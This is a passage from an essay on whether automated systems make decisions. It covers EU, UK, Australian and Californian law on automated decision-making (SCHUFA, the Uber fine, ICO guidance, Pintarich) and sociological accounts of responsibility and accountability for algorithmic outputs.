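The Court nevertheless ruled that the score was a decision. It reasoned that Article 22 covers anything that significantly affects a person, which is broad enough to include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse applicants with insufficient scores "in almost all cases". If a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, calculating the score is already an automated decision.

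This makes the agency the decision-maker instead of the bank. Even if a bank employee signed OQ's refusal, that would not help SCHUFA, because no person took part in calculating the score.

The Court also argued that a narrower reading would leave a gap in people's protection. The GDPR entitles anyone subject to an automated decision to meaningful information about the logic behind it. If only the lender's refusal were a decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ this information. The lender might owe it to her but generally could not provide it, since it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Companies could then avoid Article 22 by having one firm calculate the score and another refuse the loan.

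The gap is a good reason to make SCHUFA explain its scores, but it doesn't show that scoring someone is a decision. Legislators could close the gap by requiring credit agencies to explain every score, whether or not they call scoring a decision. The finding about banks' behaviour is more relevant to whether machines decide, because it is evidence that a low score usually determines the outcome of an application. This gives the score what Aghion and Tirole call real authority.

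In a 2025 case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the same court explained what people must be told about an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit assessment. The Court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. For instance, a bank could tell a loan applicant that it would have approved her if she had owed 3,000 less.

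### When the same score is sometimes a decision

The finding that banks refuse applicants with low scores "in almost all cases" does not quite establish that they rely on the score. Suppose a bank refuses 97 of 100 applicants with low scores. The loan officers may have relied on the scores, but they may also have seen missed payments on the applicants' bank statements, and the same missed payments may have lowered the scores. The bank could find out by having officers assess some files without the scores.

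The Court did not need such a test because the question it received was based on the premise that lenders draw strongly on the score. In later disputes, someone will have to prove that they do.

Genicot welcomes the ruling but sees a practical problem. Whether a score is a decision seems to depend on what its buyer does with it. If one bank rejects everyone below a certain score and another treats the score as one factor among several, the same 85.96% is a decision at the first bank but not at the second. Employers and insurance companies use credit scores too. The agency must tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, so it would need to know in advance how each buyer will use the score.

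This result reasonably describes who controls the outcome, but it is a less suitable basis for legal duties, because a company needs to know its duties before it acts.

Genicot suggests treating every credit agency score as a decision. He cites the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies to tell people their scores and the key factors that lowered them, for a reasonable fee, regardless of how the scores will be used. His approach would be easier to apply, but under Article 22 it would also make every score unlawful unless an exception applied, including scores that no lender ever consulted. The US rule avoids this problem because it requires disclosure without classifying the score as a decision.

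### The Uber fine

European regulators have also applied Article 22 where the same company ran the software and imposed the consequences. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for how it deactivated drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems suspended drivers when they suspected fraud or when customers' reviews were too low, and removed drivers permanently if their reviews stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were inactive.

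The French regulator, CNIL, received the original complaint and worked on the case with the Dutch authority. Its *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that Uber's deactivations of drivers were automated decisions because no human took part in them. The GDPR prohibits neither scoring drivers nor deactivating them, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. Rijo quotes the Dutch authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, as saying that the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being".

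Uber disputes part of this account. According to Newsbeast's *Ολλανδία* ("Netherlands"), the company says it never automated permanent deactivations and that only 126 drivers across Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber says its policies include human reviews. The company has appealed, and in early October no court had given a final ruling.

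The two sides disagree about whether a person took part in the decisions, and when. Neither needs a theory of whether software can form intentions or have reasons. Verdier speaks of a computer making decisions on its own, but the authority's case would have been the same if she had said that Uber made the decisions without anyone reviewing them.

Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU rules on data. Under the proposal, a company could rely on the exception for contracts even if a human could have made the decision. This would affect when automated decisions are lawful, but not what counts as one. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that the EU's member states agreed their position on the package on 21 October 2026. They will begin negotiating with the European Parliament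 once it has its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

### Meaningful human involvement in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The new Articles 22A to 22D took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a change from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards.

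A British bank may let software refuse loans without needing a legal exception, unless the decision uses especially sensitive data, such as health records. It must inform applicants about these decisions and let them respond, contest the result and obtain human intervention. The bank doesn't owe applicants these safeguards if a loan officer is meaningfully involved in each refusal, so whether they apply depends on what counts as meaningful involvement.

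The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on this question in March 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a reviewer should have the authority to change the decision and should assess it while she can still affect the outcome. She should consider the data behind the decision and be trained to understand the system's logic and limitations. The organisation should record what she did.

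These conditions apply to each decision separately. If a loan officer spot-checks 50 of 1,000 automatic refusals, the other 950 are still solely automated. A review after a customer complains doesn't count as human involvement in the original decision. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's system sets credit limits in real time and an employee reviews a limit only if the customer challenges it. The ICO regards the original decision as automated because the employee had no part in it.

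Designing the system does not count as meaningful involvement in a decision, because it happens long before the system handles anyone's case and cannot change a specific outcome. The credit manager who chose the 14.3% cutoff is therefore not meaningfully involved in refusing an applicant next month. In the ICO's view, choosing a rule is not the same as deciding each case under it. An employee who only types the applicant's details into the system is not meaningfully involved either.

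Organisations must also consider how far a decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The ICO says this matters because profiling is often so complex that reviewers find it hard to explain or challenge. For example, an officer can check an applicant's stated income against his payslips, but she has no document that would show whether a 12% estimate of his risk is right.

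The *Data Protection Act 2018* contains a similar test for law enforcement, but it covers only decisions with an adverse effect. Under the general rules, automatically approving a benefit or licence can be a significant decision, just as refusing one can. Ministers can specify by regulation that certain kinds of human involvement do or do not count as meaningful, so they could settle a doubtful case without new evidence about how reviewers behave.

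The ICO consulted on its draft guidance until 29 May 2026 and expected to publish a final version that summer, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) explains that the previous guidance will remain available until the update is final. The ICO must also prepare a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Courts will have to take the code into account where relevant, but it is not expected to take effect before 2027.

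### Payment cards and tenants

The ICO's criteria for reviewers matter only if there is a decision to review. The ICO defines a decision as "a conclusion or outcome, reached after consideration or analysis", that may influence what someone does or engage a person's rights. This includes a video service's choice of which film to recommend. The ICO accepts that this is a solely automated decision but thinks it will not usually be significant enough for the rules to apply.

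The ICO does not treat a system as making a decision if it only applies a simple rule set by a person. If a shop decides in advance which payment cards to accept, its terminal applies the shop's decision when it rejects a card. By contrast, a lettings platform makes decisions about people if it analyses their rental history, payments, behaviour and ratings from past landlords, and then blocks some of them from renting expensive properties.

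The two examples are easy to classify because they differ in several ways. The terminal applies a rule that a person wrote, and it evaluates nothing about the customer. Some loan systems have only one of these features. The credit manager, like the shop, wrote the whole rule, which is to refuse anyone whose debt payments exceed 40% of their income. But the software applies that rule to facts about the applicant's finances, as the lettings platform does.

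The bank could quote the ICO's statement that a decision involves more than "just applying a rule that a human has already set". An applicant could reply that the ICO gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant effect. The draft doesn't settle the matter, but the applicant has the better argument, since the software compares her debts with her income and refuses her because of the result.

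The bank could even try to stretch the exclusion to the default model by arguing that a person also set the 14.3% cutoff. That argument is weaker because the cutoff has to be applied to an estimate of the applicant's risk, which the model produces by analysing her data.

It is also doubtful that people need less protection from simple rules. In another of the ICO's examples, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a certain number of times, and a manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful human involvement. If the employer removed the manager, the system would send the warning itself after counting late arrivals, a task about as simple as recognising a payment card. But the clock may have been wrong, or the employee may have had permission to arrive late, so she would need someone to hear her case as much as an applicant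 refused by a complicated model does.

Uber's case raises the same problem. Removing drivers whose ratings stay below a threshold is a simple rule, and the Dutch authority readily called the result an automated decision. A regulator using the ICO's definition could agree on the grounds that ratings evaluate a driver's work. It would then have to explain why customers' evaluations count as evaluation by the system, which may only average them.

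### What the regulator found in recruitment

In March 2026 the ICO also published a report on automated recruitment, based on discussions with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Many of them said their tools supported human decisions. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's data protection blog, the ICO's evidence suggested that humans were often not meaningfully involved and that the tools themselves were producing decisions with significant effects on candidates. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* quotes the ICO's main finding, that many employers were "likely relying on solely automated decisions" for part of the process.

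An employer could easily mistake an automated decision for a human one. Suppose a program picks 50 applications out of 1,000 and a recruiter reads those 50 carefully. She may sincerely say that she chose whom to interview, but under the ICO's criteria, the 950 rejections she never saw are solely automated. The employer has to apply the test to each candidate, even if its description of the tool fits what the recruiter does.

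The finding can't show how common the problem is across the UK, because the employers took part voluntarily and "many" is not a precise figure. Employers who volunteer to talk to a regulator may be more confident than others that they comply, so the problem could be worse among those who didn't take part.

The finding also casts doubt on official figures about automation. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's likely effects, reports that only 1% of UK businesses that handle digitised personal data said they used automated decision-making in 2024, compared with 10% of large firms. It notes that many organisations call their systems "decision support" and infer from human involvement that they fall outside the definition. The assessment concludes that the true number of solely automated systems is low because many systems keep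 people involved. But in the recruitment report, many employers who said people were involved appear to have been wrong.

The assessment cites a survey of organisations using AI in which 84% said they checked its outputs, 67% said they did so significantly, and 2% reported no oversight. An organisation that spot-checks one output in twenty could truthfully be among the 84%, even though most of its decisions would have no meaningful human involvement. The assessment also reports that 55% of AI applications at UK financial firms involved automated decision-making, but that only 2% of these were fully autonomous. The firms were evidently using "automated decision-making" more broadly than the ICO, whose definition excludes any decision in which a person is meaningfully involved.

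### An Australian letter

An Australian court used a very different test in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Mr Pintarich owed income tax and interest on it. A tax officer entered information into a program for producing standard letters, and the resulting letter said that the tax office would accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, including interest. Pintarich paid it, but the tax office later told him that the letter had been a mistake and that he still owed interest.

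Two of the three judges agreed with the tax office that it had not decided to waive the interest. In their view, a decision generally requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it in an outward act. Sending the letter was an outward act, but the officer had never considered whether to waive the interest.

The third judge, Justice Kerr, dissented. He thought automated systems were overtaking the traditional expectation that every decision involves a human mind. In his view, whether there has been a decision depends on the circumstances. He also objected to letting officials disown what looks like a decision by saying it did not match what they had in mind.

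The majority's view fits some accidents well, such as a bank's computer paying out on an application that nobody approved. But Pintarich could not know what the officer was thinking, and he had paid a large sum in reliance on the letter. The law could protect people in his position without calling the letter a decision, for instance by holding the office to what it wrote, but Kerr's approach protects them more directly.

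The majority's test has a troubling consequence when no officer is involved. Suppose a public agency's software refuses a small business a grant and sends the letter itself. Nobody has gone through a mental process about this applicant, so the refusal would not be a decision unless another law treated it as one. Australia's main statute for challenging federal officials in court applies mostly to decisions, so the business might find the refusal harder to challenge because the agency had automated it. European and British rules, by contrast, give the applicant additional rights because no person was involved.

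The judges' view resembles the philosophical account in which deciding means forming an intention, but that does not mean they ruled on whether machines can decide. They looked for a mental process in the tax officer, and nobody argued that a program for filling in standard letters had one.

### California's narrower wording

California's privacy regulations, which took effect in January 2026, apply to technology that uses personal information to replace or substantially replace human decision-making. Businesses that use it for significant decisions, such as lending or hiring, have until January 2027 to comply with the requirements on automated decisions. A business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other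 relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

An earlier draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, for example by producing a score that the person uses as a key factor. It would have covered a scoring system used by a loan officer who studies an applicant's whole file but gives the score a lot of weight. The final regulations do not cover that system, because it does not replace the officer.

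### A loan on which the tests disagree

The laws use three main tests. The test in the SCHUFA judgment is how much an output influences the result. Under the British and Californian rules, it is whether a person controls the result. The majority in *Pintarich*, an Australian case, required someone to have reached a conclusion in their mind. In the table, an outside agency supplies the credit score, and the last column applies the Australian reasoning as if the lender were a public body.

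| How the lender refuses the loan | Influence (SCHUFA) | Human control (UK and California) | Mental process (*Pintarich* majority) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software refuses everyone with a low score, and nobody opens the file | The score is an automated decision | The refusal is an automated decision | No decision |
| An officer signs the refusals without reading the files | The score is an automated decision | The refusal is an automated decision | Uncertain, because she may have reached no conclusion about the applicant |
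| An officer studies each file but gives the score so much weight that she refuses nearly everyone with a low one | The score is an automated decision | The refusal is not an automated decision | The officer made a decision |

The careful officer in the last row is the hardest case. She is trained, has enough time, considers the payslips and may approve anyone she likes, but she has concluded that the agency's scores are usually right. Under the British rules, she is meaningfully involved, so her refusal is not solely automated. Under the SCHUFA judgment, however, the agency has made an automated decision, because the bank draws strongly on the score and refuses low scorers in almost all cases.

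Both conclusions can be correct because they concern different acts, the agency's calculation and the bank's refusal. A British court could reach both in the same case, since the ICO's definition of a decision is broad enough to include a score that influences a lender. The ICO's examples mostly treat the final step as the decision, as with the manager who issues a warning after reviewing the clocking-in data, but the definition doesn't require this.

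Which step the law treats as the decision matters to the applicant. If the score contains an error, such as someone else's unpaid debt, the officer may study the file carefully and still miss it, because the agency hasn't told her how it calculated the score. The applicant then needs the agency's explanation, and Article 22 gives the applicant a right to it only if the score is itself a decision. If the score is accurate but the officer has overlooked a new job that begins next week, the applicant instead needs someone at the bank who can reconsider the refusal.

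## Who is held to have decided

In the SCHUFA case, the credit agency said that lenders made the decisions, and a lender could have replied that it relied on the agency's score. The Court attributed the decision to the agency. The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, in *Die Paradoxie des Entscheidens* ("The paradox of deciding"), suggests that people in organisations similarly attribute decisions to someone all the time, so that they know whom to influence and who must account for the result. The attribution need not match anything that person actually thought.

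### Decisions as communications

People normally think of a decision as a partly arbitrary choice, since nothing is left to decide once the facts fix the answer. Luhmann looks for this arbitrary element in what other people attribute to the decider, not in her feelings. He also treats intentions as something others have to assume before they can say who decided.

*The Communicative Constitution of the World* (Grothe-Hammer, 2022) explains that, on this account, a decision is a message that people understand as a choice that could have gone otherwise. "We are hiring candidate A" communicates that the firm could have hired candidate B, whereas "I love you" communicates only its content. A bank's refusal letter is a decision in this sense because the applicant knows that the bank could have said yes.

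Someone can therefore decide without noticing. Suppose a loan officer forgets a file and the bank's offer to the applicant expires. When the applicant complains, the loan officer's manager asks her why she decided to let the offer expire. Luhmann says people in an organisation can treat almost any behaviour as a decision once it causes a problem, and his examples include arriving late and operating a machine.

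Job titles affect who gets credit for a decision. Luhmann observes that staff prepare a matter, then let their superior decide it and enjoy doing so, although everyone, including the superior, knows how the preparation steers her. Her step looks difficult and important because people call only that step a decision. A higher body that always appoints a committee's candidate benefits in the same way.

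Luhmann's view would contradict the majority in *Pintarich*, the Australian tax case. On his view, the letter would be a decision whatever the officer had in mind, because Pintarich understood it as a choice to accept less money.

This account explains how people come to treat someone as the decider, but not whether they are right to. If an insurer names a doctor as the person who denied a claim, the insurer treats her as the decider whether or not she read the file, but the patient has good reason to ask whether she did.

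### How uncertainty disappears between a score and a letter

Luhmann borrows the idea of uncertainty absorption from the organisation theorists James March and Herbert Simon. Someone absorbs uncertainty when she draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on only the conclusion.

The bank refused the applicant on Tuesday because its nightly model had just raised its estimate of his default risk to 14.5%. That figure came from 1,010 similar borrowers, 146 of whom had defaulted. If these borrowers are a random sample of people like him, the 95% confidence interval for their default rate runs from about 12.3% to 16.6%. Lending to such people would earn the bank an average of 139 at the low end and lose it an average of 162 at the high end. The evidence barely favours refusing him, but each step makes this harder to see.

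| Step | What the bank passes on | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The model estimates his risk | 14.5% | The 1,010 records and the range from 12.3% to 16.6% |
| The program applies the cutoff | "Refuse" | That the estimate was less than 0.2 points above the cutoff, and that the cost of a default is itself an estimate |
| The bank writes to him | "We cannot offer you a loan" | That the refusal depended on an estimate at all |
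| The branch prepares a mailing about credit cards | A list without his name | That he applied and nearly succeeded |

Nobody made a mistake, since the bank had to answer him and 14.5% was its best estimate. But an officer who saw the range might have asked for another payslip, while the employee who prepares the mailing doesn't see the range and so has no reason to ask.

March and Simon said this happens when people report conclusions. Luhmann thinks it happens whenever people accept one decision as the starting point for another. An organisation could not function if its staff re-examined every earlier decision before making a new one, since they would also have to re-examine the re-examinations.

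People may accept a conclusion for reasons that have little to do with its quality. Luhmann mentions trust that its author could justify it, but also fear that a question will seem like a provocation, respect for another department's territory, and having enough work of their own. Aghion and Tirole's manager approves proposals because she knows less than her analyst, but Luhmann's list suggests that an output can also gain real authority over people who know enough to question it.

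Old conclusions can also come to look like facts. Luhmann writes that organisations depend on the results of many years of absorbed uncertainty, and that these results seem to confirm themselves, especially if a risk has turned out well. For example, if a bank stops lending to a group of people because their estimated risk is just above the cutoff, it will soon receive no new repayments from them that could show the estimate was too high.

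### Responsibility without accountability

Besio, Fedtke and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic responsibility without accountability*, apply Luhmann's distinction between responsibility and accountability to algorithms that rely on large amounts of data. Taking responsibility means absorbing uncertainty on behalf of others, while being accountable means having to answer for errors. An officer who tells her manager that an applicant is a bad risk takes responsibility, because the manager can act without reading the file. Besio and colleagues argue that algorithms can do this too, but that nobody can hold them accountable when they are wrong.

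A human officer who vouches for a conclusion is usually also the person the manager questions later. If a model supplies the conclusion, responsibility is spread over people and technology, and the people may disagree about which of them has to answer for it. Besio and colleagues think this can damage trust within an organisation and its ability to innovate. That seems plausible, since an employee who expects to answer for a model's errors has a reason to avoid using it for anything new.

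The claim that "algorithms take responsibility" uses Luhmann's sense of responsibility, which requires only absorbing uncertainty for someone else. Even a spreadsheet that turns a year of sales into one average does this for whoever reads the average. *Responsibility and Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* instead connects responsibility with everyday praise and blame, and accountability with organised rules for rewarding or punishing behaviour. On that usage, the default model takes no responsibility, because nobody gains anything by blaming it. The claim that algorithms take responsibility is therefore about real authority, and does not support the idea that the model has the capacity to decide.

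Grothe-Hammer argues in *Die De-Organisation von Organisation* that an algorithm never chooses, because its output either follows from its input or is random. He adds that people who work under if-then rules differ from algorithms because they often break the rules. But someone who receives an algorithm's output can still understand it as a choice that could have gone otherwise, since different inputs would have produced a different result. Grothe-Hammer concludes that there are algorithmic decisions even though algorithms don't choose. His argument that they don't choose would fail if List is right that a deterministic system can have alternatives, but the rest of his account doesn't depend on that argument.

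Grothe-Hammer's example is from 2015, when Barack Obama was president and Google Maps showed the White House to people who typed in a racist phrase. No employee had selected this result. The program had learned it from what people outside the company had written. Google nevertheless apologised and switched off some functions of the service. Grothe-Hammer takes this to show that an algorithmic decision still creates a need to hold someone accountable, and that the organisation is held accountable even when its members contributed almost nothing to the result. But Google's employees had built a program that learned from whatever strangers wrote, which did much to make such a result possible.

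Akahori (2025), in *Observing Algorithmic Decision-Making*, draws on sociocybernetics, the study of how social systems observe themselves and other things. He asks how people interpret AI, rather than what AI is. He identifies "final judgment by humans" as the point at which people stop accepting AI decision-making. He expects the spread of such systems to change what people mean by "human" and "decision-making", and thinks sociologists will have to stop taking the human being as their starting point.

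Akahori offers a framework but does not measure how many people insist on a human decision. Luhmann's account suggests that applicants might insist on one because they can then attribute a refusal to a named official and address their objections to that person. The official's signature is enough for this, even if the official never opened the file. A bank could therefore gain acceptance for its refusals by adding a person who changes none of them, which is close to what Green feared from oversight rules.

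### The sentence on the IBM slide

The best-known objection to letting machines decide concerns accountability. The Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, by the philosopher Trystan Goetze, quotes a slide from a 1979 IBM presentation, which says that "a computer can never be held accountable" and therefore "must never make a management decision". This argument needs a second premise, which the slide leaves out.

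1. Nobody can ever hold a computer accountable.
2. Only someone whom others can hold accountable should make management decisions.
3. So a computer must never make a management decision.

The conclusion is about who should decide, so it can't show that computers do not decide. Banning them from deciding would be pointless if they were unable to. A man who drives without a licence is still driving, even though he should not be. Members of a committee who vote by secret ballot have still voted, even if nobody can hold any of them to account for their votes. People are also often held accountable for things they did not decide. A minister may resign over a mistake by an official she never met, and nobody infers that the mistake was hers.

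The second premise can also be challenged. One might require only that somebody be accountable for every decision, whoever or whatever makes it. A bank could then let software refuse loans if the bank named in advance a manager who had to answer for each refusal. This requirement is roughly Alrawashdeh's condition for derivative decisions.

Goetze gives reasons for wanting the decider itself to be accountable. An applicant who suspects bias can ask a human adviser for her reasons and, if they are poor, complain to her supervisor or a regulator. An applicant without a credit history can mention that he is a student, which may entitle him to a better offer, but a program with no field for this can't take it into account.

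Some of these complaints are about design. The repayment agent can consider a fact that nobody anticipated and reply with reasons, but it has no salary or reputation to lose if the reasons are bad. Anyone who thinks deciders need to have something to lose, because it makes them careful, can keep the second premise. However, many human arrangements would then fail the same test, including the secret ballot.

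### Responsibility gaps

Naming an accountable manager may be unfair to her. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines which learn while they operate can act in ways that no one controls well enough to be fairly held responsible. The manufacturer didn't write the rule the machine is now following, and the operator can't predict what the machine will do.

Goetze explains the gap by two conditions philosophers commonly place on responsibility. A person must have been in control of what she did and in a position to know what she was doing. The nightly model's refusal on Tuesday seems to fail both conditions, since no employee approved it and none knew on Monday which weights the model would have the next morning. Even if several people partly meet the conditions, each may have contributed so little that it's hard to say who should answer for what. Beckers and Teubner,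 in *Human–algorithm hybrids as (quasi-)organizations*, argue that people and algorithms can become so intertwined that nobody can attribute the result to an individual, and that one should then view the combination as a collective actor.

However, the two conditions can also apply before the refusal, when the bank's staff installed the model. The staff were in control then, and they knew they wouldn't be able to foresee the model's weights. They also knew that any such model refuses some people who would have repaid. Most wrong refusals are of this kind, and the staff can't excuse them by saying that nobody could have predicted which applicants would be affected. The gap is more serious where a system does something that careful people had no reason to expect, or where each of them relied on assurances from someone else.

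Goetze would deal with what remains by asking people to take responsibility even when nobody can fairly blame them. When a child breaks a neighbour's window, the parents didn't control the throw, but they apologise, explain what happened and try to put it right. Goetze thinks developers and the institutions that use a system are connected to it in a similar way through their professional roles, so they should be ready to explain its decisions and should replace it if they can't. This gives the refused applicant someone to turn to, but it doesn't settle which of several firms must pay him if he lost his house because of the refusal.

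### Moral crumple zones

In practice, someone usually gets the blame. Grothe-Hammer notes that organisations hold people responsible for decisions they had hardly anything to do with. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. She argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system may take the blame for a failure they barely controlled, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

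One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude. They made serious errors, and all 228 people on board died. An account that ends with pilot error leaves out Elish's point that a system which flies the aircraft almost all the time takes away pilots' practice, then returns control to them when flying is hardest.

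A loan officer can end up in the same position if she has two minutes for each file and signs a refusal based on another person's unpaid debt. The bank disciplines her because its records show her name. The form doesn't name the executive who set the pace or the agency that supplied the wrong debt. This moral crumple zone differs from a responsibility gap because the applicant has someone to blame, though it is the wrong person.

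The term doesn't fit every operator who takes the blame. If the officer had half an hour, the relevant documents and the authority to refuse the recommendation, but signed without looking, she had control and failed to use it. We need to know what she could have done before we conclude that she is a scapegoat.

### Whoever commissioned the system

Williamson would hold the people who commissioned the technology ultimately responsible, rather than the officer or the software. He argues that any chain of technology, followed back far enough, leads to one or more such people. He compares blaming the technology alone to blaming his phone because he got wet.

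He thinks the habit is also convenient for some companies. When large advertising firms sponsor research on bias and fairness, people discuss flaws in the technology and pay less attention to what the firms use it for. He sees a precedent in privacy. A company can keep everyone's data perfectly secure and still use it to manipulate them, so treating privacy as secrecy misses the harm that concerns him.

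Williamson's umbrella example makes responsibility look simpler than it usually is. Williamson both chose the rule about the forecast and got soaked, whereas a loan applicant suffers from a rule that other people chose and that he can't change. This strengthens the case for looking at whoever commissioned the system, because the commissioner has less reason than Williamson to notice when the rule works badly.

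But the commissioner isn't always the right person to blame. If a vendor knew that its default model confused people with similar names and sold it to the bank without saying so, the vendor is more at fault than the bank that commissioned it. Williamson admits that it is currently hard to work out who is at the end of the chain. Even a commissioner who is responsible may not have decided the case, as with the people who wrote the hospital guidelines.

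### Whether "the algorithm decided" hides anyone

Suppose a bank tells a refused applicant that "the algorithm decided". If the algorithm is the credit manager's rule to refuse anyone whose debt payments exceed 40% of income, the phrase obscures her role. She chose the limit, knew whom it would exclude and could raise it at any time. The bank could just as truthfully say "Our credit manager set a limit, and you are over it", and the applicant would then know what to challenge.

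The phrase is more informative with the nightly model, because no employee chose that day's weights. He learns from it that the people at the bank may not be able to explain the refusal without investigating. The loss of control is real, but the phrase leaves out that people at the bank chose to accept it when they let the model update without review.

So the phrase can both describe a loss of control and hide the people involved. It may be the best available explanation of why this applicant got this answer on this day, but it fails as an excuse, because people can be answerable for a result that none of them chose. Banks have written "Your application was unsuccessful" for much longer, and that hides even more, since it mentions neither the software nor anyone who works there.

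## Whether more data moves decisions to machines

The bank's staff chose to let their model update every night without review. Some writers on big data think choices like this will become hard to avoid. In their view, machines predict better as organisations collect more data, so decisions pass to the machines.

### Three proponents

*The End of Theory* (Anderson, 2008), an essay by the editor of *Wired*, argues that very large collections of data make scientific models unnecessary. Its main example is Google, which ranked web pages by the links to them without any theory of why one page was better than another. "With enough data, the numbers speak for themselves," Anderson wrote. The essay is about how scientists learn things, not who makes decisions. A scientist who gives up on theories still has to choose what to study and what to do about the results.

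In *Big Data*, McAfee and Brynjolfsson (2012) offered managers a "simple formula" in which big data leads to better predictions, which lead to better decisions. They also thought big data would change who decides. When data are scarce, it makes sense to rely on experienced people, who are usually senior when the decision is important. When data are plentiful, executives should give way when the data contradict their judgment, and companies should put the right to decide where the information is. But they still wanted people to set the goals and ask the questions, so much of the authority would move from senior people to other people.

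The historian Yuval Noah Harari goes further, predicting in Luckbox's *A Future Without Free Will* that algorithms will understand his feelings better than he does and that "authority will probably shift from humans to computers". He told Nautilus that people still have this authority in theory, but in practice it has been moving to the algorithm. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, people keep formal authority but lose real authority. Harari finds this more frightening than a robot revolt, because in a revolt people could at least believe that nobody does the job better than they do.

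Together, these writers suggest the following argument.

1. More data gives better predictions.
2. Better predictions give better decisions.
3. Decisions go to whoever or whatever makes them best.
4. So as data grow, decisions move to machines.

The argument is about real authority, so it doesn't depend on whether machines can form intentions or have reasons. Someone who thinks machines can't do either could restate the conclusion as a claim that people will settle fewer and fewer questions themselves.

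### Whether more data gives better predictions

More data sometimes clearly moves a decision to machines. McAfee and Brynjolfsson describe a large American airline that relied on its pilots to estimate their landing times during the final approach, when they were busy with other tasks. About 30% of flights into the airline's main hub landed at least five minutes earlier or later than estimated, and 10% were off by at least ten minutes. These gaps almost disappeared after the airline began buying estimates from PASSUR, a company that tracks planes by radar and compares each one with earlier flights in similar conditions.

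The task suits this method unusually well because every plane lands within minutes, and PASSUR then learns whether its estimate was right. A bank waits years to learn whether a loan will be repaid, and it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

More data can mean records of more borrowers or more facts about each borrower. The nightly model's 14.5% estimate came from 1,010 borrowers, so the group's true default rate could easily have been anywhere from 12.3% to 16.6%. With a hundred times as many borrowers and the same default rate, the range would shrink to roughly 14.2% to 14.7%, but the bank still couldn't tell which 14 or 15 of every 100 borrowers would default.

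An automated system needs more facts about each person to distinguish people who otherwise look the same to it. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness and machine learning, uses car insurance to show why this is difficult. An insurer that knows only that an applicant drives a red sports car will charge a skilled driver as much as a reckless one. It could distinguish them by recording how they drive, but each added fact divides its customers into smaller groups. For example, people who live near a badly designed junction may have more accidents, but the insurer can discover this only if enough of its customers live there.

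Some of the relevant facts don't exist yet when a system makes its prediction. The chapter points out that people commit some crimes on impulse when an opportunity comes up. It also discusses the tools child protection agencies use to screen for the risk of abuse, and puts the typical accuracy of a deployed model at 0.7 to 0.8, where 0.5 is chance. At 0.75, if we pair a random child who will suffer abuse with a random child who won't, the first gets the higher risk score three times out of four. This may still be more accurate than the agency's staff, but the tool will miss many children who will suffer abuse and flag many who won't.

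In other cases the fact exists but the form has no place for it. The chapter describes an American system for working out who should receive a state-provided caregiver. One field asked about foot problems, and an assessor entered "none" for a person whose foot had been amputated, an error that collecting more of the same forms would not have corrected.

Past decisions also affect which outcomes an organisation can learn from. Suppose the bank's officers have lent to people with irregular incomes only if a relative guaranteed the loan, and the bank's records don't mention guarantors. Of these borrowers, 5% default, while 20% of similar people without a guarantor would default. A model fitted to the records will estimate 5% for everyone with an irregular income. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 7% with 500 such loans, and from 4.8% to 5.2% with 50,000. The extra data make the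 bank more confident in a figure that is wrong for most new applicants. If the bank relies on the model, it will expect to earn 650 on each loan without a guarantor but will lose 400 on average.

Esposito's *Artificial Communication?* (2017) lists critics' objections to Anderson, including danah boyd and Kate Crawford's warning about apophenia, or seeing patterns where none exist. If a bank checks 1,000 facts that have nothing to do with default, using a test that wrongly finds a connection 5% of the time, it will find about 50 connections by chance. According to the textbook chapter, this problem is manageable because chance patterns become rarer in large samples and usually disappear when researchers test a model on records they set aside.

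The chapter's greater concern is real patterns that stop holding. Its example is a running coach in a town whose only shoe supplier sells small sizes only in red and large sizes only in blue. If runners with bigger feet are faster, a coach who picks everyone in blue shoes will get a fast team until the supplier changes its colours. The coach can't foresee that change from earlier seasons' records, however many there are.

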